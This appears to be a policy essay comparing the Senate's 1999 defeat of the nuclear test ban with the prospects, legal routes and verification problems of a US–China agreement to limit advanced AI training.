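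The public evidence does not settle the matter. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near China's old test site at Lop Nur, and that it was almost certainly an explosion. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, reports that Floyd first said the network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test that day. Eleven days later he said it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far too weak for the network to identify their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

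If the American accusations are true, the opponents of 1999 were right that other countries would cheat. But defeating the treaty did not necessarily protect the United States, which refrained from testing anyway. It accepted the disadvantage Robinson had described without gaining the right to request inspections. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Yeaw quoted Robinson's phrase in February to argue for a return to testing. Still, a yes vote in 1999 would not by itself have put inspectors at Lop Nur, because other countries were also holding out.

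Governments could narrow the dispute without the treaty. In 2009 a commission that Congress had set up, with Schlesinger as vice-chairman, recommended that the five main nuclear powers agree on exactly which tests the ban covers and start on-site inspections before entry into force. In 2023 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency suggested that American, Russian and Chinese experts observe one another's experiments. Neither Russia nor China had accepted by the end of that year. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that China had raised the idea of mutual visits to nuclear laboratories.

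### How the ban outlived the vote

Hours after the Senate rejected the treaty, Clinton promised that the United States would continue its moratorium on testing. Congress had imposed the moratorium in 1992, despite George H. W. Bush's misgivings, through a law that allowed testing to resume if another country tested after September 1996. India did so in 1998, and since then the moratorium has depended on each president's choice. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but kept the moratorium, as did his successors.

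The moratorium's survival also suggests that the treaty's more alarmed supporters overstated the danger. Clinton had warned that a no vote risked "a much more dangerous future", but countries did not begin testing one after another. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998.

The legal effect of Clinton's signature remained in dispute. Five days after the vote, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright assured foreign ministers that the United States would still meet its obligations as a signatory. Lott and Helms replied that the Senate had ended those obligations. The Bush administration later took their side in practice. In 2008, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to Kyl that the country did not intend to join the treaty and that its signature created no current obligation. The government changed its position again under Barack Obama, and in 2016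 it joined the other four main nuclear powers in stating that a nuclear test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

In 2011 Spring, who opposed the treaty, urged senators to ask Obama to announce that the United States would never ratify it, partly to free the country from a signatory's duties. His request suggests that the 1999 vote had not already done so.

The Senate never returned to the treaty. The day after the vote, Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican who had opposed the treaty, and the Democrat Joseph Lieberman said they would look for a version the Senate could approve. In 2007, 41 Republicans signed a letter from Kyl objecting even to a line in a defense bill that urged ratification. Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". For a time Democrats and their allies held 60 seats, so he needed only seven Republican votes. But he put other priorities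 first, including New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons.

When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it warned that it was ready to test if the United States did. In October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, quickly denied that nuclear explosions were planned. Weeks later the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty, explaining that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026). In February 2026 Yeaw said that the country would return to testing, but he gave no date and left the decision to Trump (AFP, *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges*, 2026).

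The United States had not resumed nuclear testing by early December 2026. In September, Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps toward a test that year, but he believed the White House was still exploring its options. In November, Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated that Russia would respond if others resumed testing, the state outlet RT reported in *Ульянов* (2026). Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same month and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by another Russian state outlet. American adherence to the ban, which most countries have treated as permanent, thus rests on a policy that one president can reverse.

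### Later votes in the Senate

Since 1999 the Senate has approved several contested treaties and rejected another. New START passed in December 2010, the UN disability convention failed in December 2012, and the Kigali Amendment, which cuts the use of a group of powerful greenhouse gases in refrigerators and air conditioners, passed in September 2022. The table compares these votes with those on the test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention. "Republicans needed" is the number of Republican votes required to reach two-thirds of the votes cast, given how many Democrats and allied independents voted yes.

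| Treaty | Vote | Republicans needed | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | 22 | 29 |
| Test ban, 1999 | 48–51 | 22 | 4 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 7 | 13 |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 61–38 | 13 | 8 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 69–27 | 16 | 21 |

The test ban's result was unusually bad. The disability convention also failed, but it won a clear majority and fell only five votes short of the required two-thirds. For every treaty in the table, a Democratic president was seeking Republican votes, and three of the five treaties were approved, so a Democratic president's backing did not guarantee a treaty's defeat.

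New START fits Deibel's argument well. It limited weapons instead of banning them, lasted ten years with one possible extension, and restored inspections in Russia that had stopped when an older treaty expired. It also had the support of Republicans who were respected on arms control. Richard Lugar, who had voted against the test ban, led the Republican effort for it, and five former Republican secretaries of state endorsed it. Obama promised more money for the nuclear weapons complex, largely to satisfy Kyl. Kyl still voted no, but 13 Republicans voted yes.

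The Kigali Amendment shows that a treaty can pass without an end date. American manufacturers wanted it because they already made the replacement chemicals and feared losing export markets if the United States stayed out. Congress had also ordered the same cuts at home in a law that Trump signed in December 2020, so American companies were already subject to them when the Senate voted on the treaty.

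The defeat of the disability convention suggests that treaties can fail even when the stakes are low. Its supporters modelled it on an existing American law, and the Obama administration said it would require no new legislation. Bob Dole, who was 89 and in a wheelchair, came to the chamber to support it. But home-schooling groups and other conservative activists argued that a UN committee might interfere with how parents raised disabled children, and 36 Republican senators had already promised to oppose any treaty brought up between the election and the new Congress. The timing gave them a reason to vote no, though the Senate had approved New START in a similar post-election session two years earlier.

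Five votes are too few to prove a rule, but each successful treaty had something that could protect a Republican who voted yes: a Republican president's earlier signature, promised spending and respected party elders, or support from industry. Retired generals and Nobel laureates backed the test ban, but their support did not provide the same protection against the party's activists. Security treaties with broad support in both parties still pass easily. In August 2022 the Senate approved Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO by 95 votes to 1.

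Floor votes also make the Senate look more willing to approve treaties than it is, because leaders usually bring up a treaty only when they expect it to pass. The test ban was unusual because its opponents wanted the vote. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a more typical case, since the full Senate has never voted on it. Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1994 and presidents of both parties later supported it, but 34 Republican senators had publicly opposed it by July 2012.

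## What an AI treaty would face in Washington

As of December 2026, the Senate has no AI treaty to vote on. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States signed in September 2024. It commits governments to protecting human rights and democracy when they use AI but sets no limit on how powerful AI may become. President Joe Biden left office without sending it to the Senate, and there is no public sign that Donald Trump has sent it since.

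Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI repeatedly in 2026 without agreeing on binding limits. After a September summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel to handle AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was due to meet by November.

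Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The two leaders' dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, and they expected to meet again in December, in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

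### What campaigners want the United States to sign

One detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably be catastrophic if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent this.

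The draft mainly limits computation. The coalition would ban any AI training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* notes that by 2025 about 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵, so the ban would keep developers from training a new model with even a tenth as much computation.

To check on one another, countries would move any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into inspected facilities. They would also track new chips from the factory onward and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

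Senators would probably scrutinize the inspections. Under the test ban, the United States would need 30 of 51 votes on an international council to get a suspicious site inspected. Under MIRI's draft, the council would start with only the United States and China as members and would have to approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so China could apparently veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre. The draft partly compensates by giving inspectors continuous access to known facilities and by having both countries use their own intelligence services, whereas the test ban excludes evidence from espionage.

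Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry. They also say governments do not yet have the political will for it. MIRI therefore suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then opening channels between officials and giving notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come later. The September incident channel resembles one of these early steps, though neither government has committed to the later ones.

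Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But Congress can't force a president to negotiate, and passing the bill would not approve any particular agreement.

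The bill's definition of superintelligence could also draw objections. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say existing models already qualify. Opponents of the test ban complained that it did not define a nuclear explosion, and opponents of an AI treaty would have at least as much to argue about with a definition this wide.

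### Eleven Republicans

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November midterms. They will hold 56 in the Congress that opens in January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). Two of the 56 are not Democrats but sit with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 56 supported an AI treaty and every senator was present, it would need 11 of the 44 Republicans, compared with the 22 of 55 that the test ban needed.

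Blocking a treaty would be harder now. Jon Kyl needed 34 opponents from among 55 Senate Republicans. If Democrats stayed united, someone repeating his campaign would need 34 of 44. Democrats will also run the Foreign Relations Committee and control the Senate schedule, so Republicans could not shelve the treaty in committee, as Jesse Helms did when he was chairman, or call a surprise vote on it.

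But this Senate sits only until January 2029, the month Trump's term ends, so no other president can send it a treaty unless he leaves office early. If Trump sent one, his signature would probably win over many Republicans, as George H. W. Bush's did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. He would still need at least 23 Democrats even if every Republican voted yes, and some Democrats might not want to give him a victory. A Democratic president would have to send a treaty to the next Senate, and voters will choose a third of its members in 2028.

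### Cheating, verification and permanence again

Michaela Dodge, a defense scholar, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, have already made a case that opponents of an AI treaty could use. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China wants controls on AI because it intends to evade them. They write that American companies would obey because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

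Dodge and Hochberg take their historical examples from Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and from Soviet arms control, so the comparison with 1999 is an inference. But their argument closely resembles Richard Perle's complaint that the test ban treated police and criminals alike.

The objection to an AI treaty is stronger than Perle's objection to the test ban in one way. The test ban would have preserved the American lead in testing, but the United States would give up its advantage in AI under MIRI's draft, as Scher and colleagues concede. That advantage is small, though. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) uses an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones.

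Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspections and ceilings can't work for AI, because people could use the same model for legal work, phishing and protein design in a single day and an inspector would see no difference. They say that the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this argument and that they edited it.

The phishing example is a good objection to an agreement that permits some uses of a model and forbids others. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's proposal, which limits the training of new models. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can verify such a limit because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors would also need to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one.

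Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, relies on the same supply chain. They admit that current controls leak, citing an alleged scheme to disguise the destination of servers sent through Singapore, and Chinese organisations that sought to rent restricted chips over the internet. Tracking chips well enough to make export controls work would also help governments verify an agreement. Verification would be harder, though, because unlike export controls it would depend on China letting inspectors into its data centres.

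Research would be much harder to inspect than chips. Better methods allow developers to train a more capable model with the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit on computation slows progress without stopping it. MIRI's draft would restrict such research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover violations, but a small team could test some ideas on very little hardware. The test ban has a similar weakness, since nobody can detect the smallest explosions. But a small AI training run becomes more useful as methods improve, while the military value of a one-ton nuclear test stays about the same.

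Negotiators could more easily answer the objection that a ban would be permanent. Finke recommends an agreement with a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Countries could also leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about the time the fastest builders have taken to construct a frontier data centre. (MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the test ban requires six.) Finke's proposal is close to what Terry Deibel thought Clinton should have sought for the test ban. But Finke points out that companies could spend the first period preparing to race again and lobbying against renewal.

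### Other ways to make an agreement

An AI treaty needs a two-thirds vote only if the president submits it to the Senate as an Article II treaty. Presidents have three other ways to make a deal with another country, one of which is not legally binding.

| Form | Whose approval it needs | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators present | Presidents have withdrawn without a Senate vote |
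| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in each house, usually after 60 senators agree to end debate | A president may withdraw, but Congress must repeal any law that came with it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | A later president may withdraw |
| Non-binding deal | The president | Either side can walk away |

A congressional-executive agreement is as binding in international law as an Article II treaty. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) passed the Senate as one in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, five short of what a treaty would have needed. Opponents later sued, arguing that it should have been a treaty, but in 2001 a federal appeals court held that this was a political question and dismissed the case. There is also a precedent from the Treaty of Versailles, which created the International Labour Organization. In 1934, 14 years after the Senate's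 final rejection of the treaty, Congress authorised the United States to join the organisation through a joint resolution, which is effectively an ordinary law.

If the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule, the Democratic caucus elected in November would need four Republicans to pass an agreement as ordinary legislation, instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. Congress could also pass special rules in advance, as it did for NAFTA, to guarantee an AI agreement a vote by simple majority. But the president would still have to negotiate the agreement and sign the law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which is harder than approving a treaty.

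Congress has used this method for nuclear weapons. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev concluded the SALT I arms talks by signing the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement, which froze the number of each country's long-range missile launchers for five years. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate, which approved it by 88 votes to 2, and asked both houses to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution. With that much support, he had little reason to fear the two-thirds rule. Congress still added its own terms. At the urging of Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who doubted the deal, it asked the president not to accept lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union in any later treaty.

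Nixon needed approval from Congress because of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, which is still in force. It bars the government from accepting an obligation to limit the armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation. The law makes it difficult for a president to accept serious arms limits alone, but it does not require 67 Senate votes.

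Nobody has tested whether the 1961 act covers AI. A limit on commercial chatbots might fall outside it, but MIRI's limit would also apply to the Pentagon, and generals would have good reason to call that militarily significant. Senators would probably also object to a joint resolution because it would take away their veto. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that the United States could make further agreements of this kind only as treaties. The declaration did not change the act, but it suggests that using a joint resolution would lose votes.

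Sole executive agreements are best suited to matters that presidents already control. Jimmy Carter used one in 1981 to free the American hostages in Iran, and the Supreme Court upheld most of its provisions on private claims against Iran. Trump could probably use one to make the Shenzhen promise about military AI binding, since it concerns how he commands the armed forces. He could not use one to make laws for American industry, because that power belongs to Congress.

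The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a non-binding political commitment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States and other countries lifted sanctions. John Kerry, who had argued for the test ban as a senator and was by then secretary of state, told a House committee why Barack Obama had not made it a treaty: "you can't pass a treaty anymore". (The Senate has since passed several.)

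Under a law it passed in May 2015, Congress could block the Iran deal only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. In September, Senate opponents of the deal won 58 votes to end debate on the resolution, two fewer than they needed. The deal therefore survived with the support of 42 senators, while the test ban had failed with 48.

In March 2015, before the Iran deal was finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. Making the deal a treaty might not have saved it, since George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate. But Obama had no lasting coalition in Congress behind the deal, and this was clear before it took effect.

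### Making companies comply

Even a treaty approved by all 100 senators might not bind AI companies. It would oblige the United States to limit training, but Congress might still have to pass a law to make that limit enforceable against companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president alone cannot make a treaty binding in American law if it needs legislation to take effect. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998.

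Presidents can already restrict chip exports, and in 2023 Biden used a Korean War-era law to order developers to report their largest training runs, though Trump revoked the order in 2025. But no federal law clearly allows a president to stop an American company from training a large model in the United States. An agreement like MIRI's would therefore almost certainly require Congress to pass a new law, which takes a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, even if two-thirds of senators had already approved the agreement as a treaty.

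A congressional-executive agreement has an advantage over a treaty because one law could both approve the agreement and impose its limits on companies. If a later president pulled out of the agreement, the domestic limits would remain until Congress repealed them. Congress could also legislate first, as it did with the refrigerants covered by the Kigali Amendment. A version of the Sanders-Casar bill could do this, but American companies would then have to accept limits before knowing whether Chinese companies would face them too.

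### How AI differs from nuclear testing

Ratifying the test ban would have required little immediate change, because the United States already had a moratorium on testing. An AI treaty along MIRI's lines would require companies to stop work they are doing now, so senators would be voting for a much larger sacrifice. Rejecting it would also have a larger effect, because there would be no existing moratorium to restrain that work.

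Private companies would bear much of the cost of an AI treaty. The government owned the nuclear test site and paid the laboratories, and no business depended on selling nuclear explosions. Investors have put enormous sums into AI on the assumption that models will keep improving, and they can lobby senators in every state. But commercial interests can also favor a treaty. Manufacturers supported the Kigali Amendment because it protected their markets. AI companies might accept a limit that also bound their rivals, and some of their leaders have publicly described superintelligence as a danger to humanity. They would have much less reason to support limits that did not bind Chinese competitors.

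AI also changes too quickly for the Senate's usual pace. The test ban spent two years in committee without becoming obsolete, because what counted as a nuclear explosion didn't change. A limit on training computation could become far too loose in that time. MIRI's draft would have a technical body adjust the limits, subject to a veto by the council's members, and would let that body's director make emergency changes for up to 30 days. Negotiators would find it hard to do without such a mechanism, but senators would then be approving limits that might tighten later without another Senate vote.

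The parties' positions on AI are less fixed than their positions on arms control were in 1999. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged state AI regulation for years, although much of the industry wanted it. That October, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. A vote on state laws and signatures on a statement are weak evidence of how senators would treat an agreement with China, and the Sanders-Casar announcement named no Republican sponsor. But Kyl began his campaign in a party whose activists already distrusted arms control, while someone starting a similar campaign against an AI treaty in 2027 could not assume that Republican activists would all be on one side.
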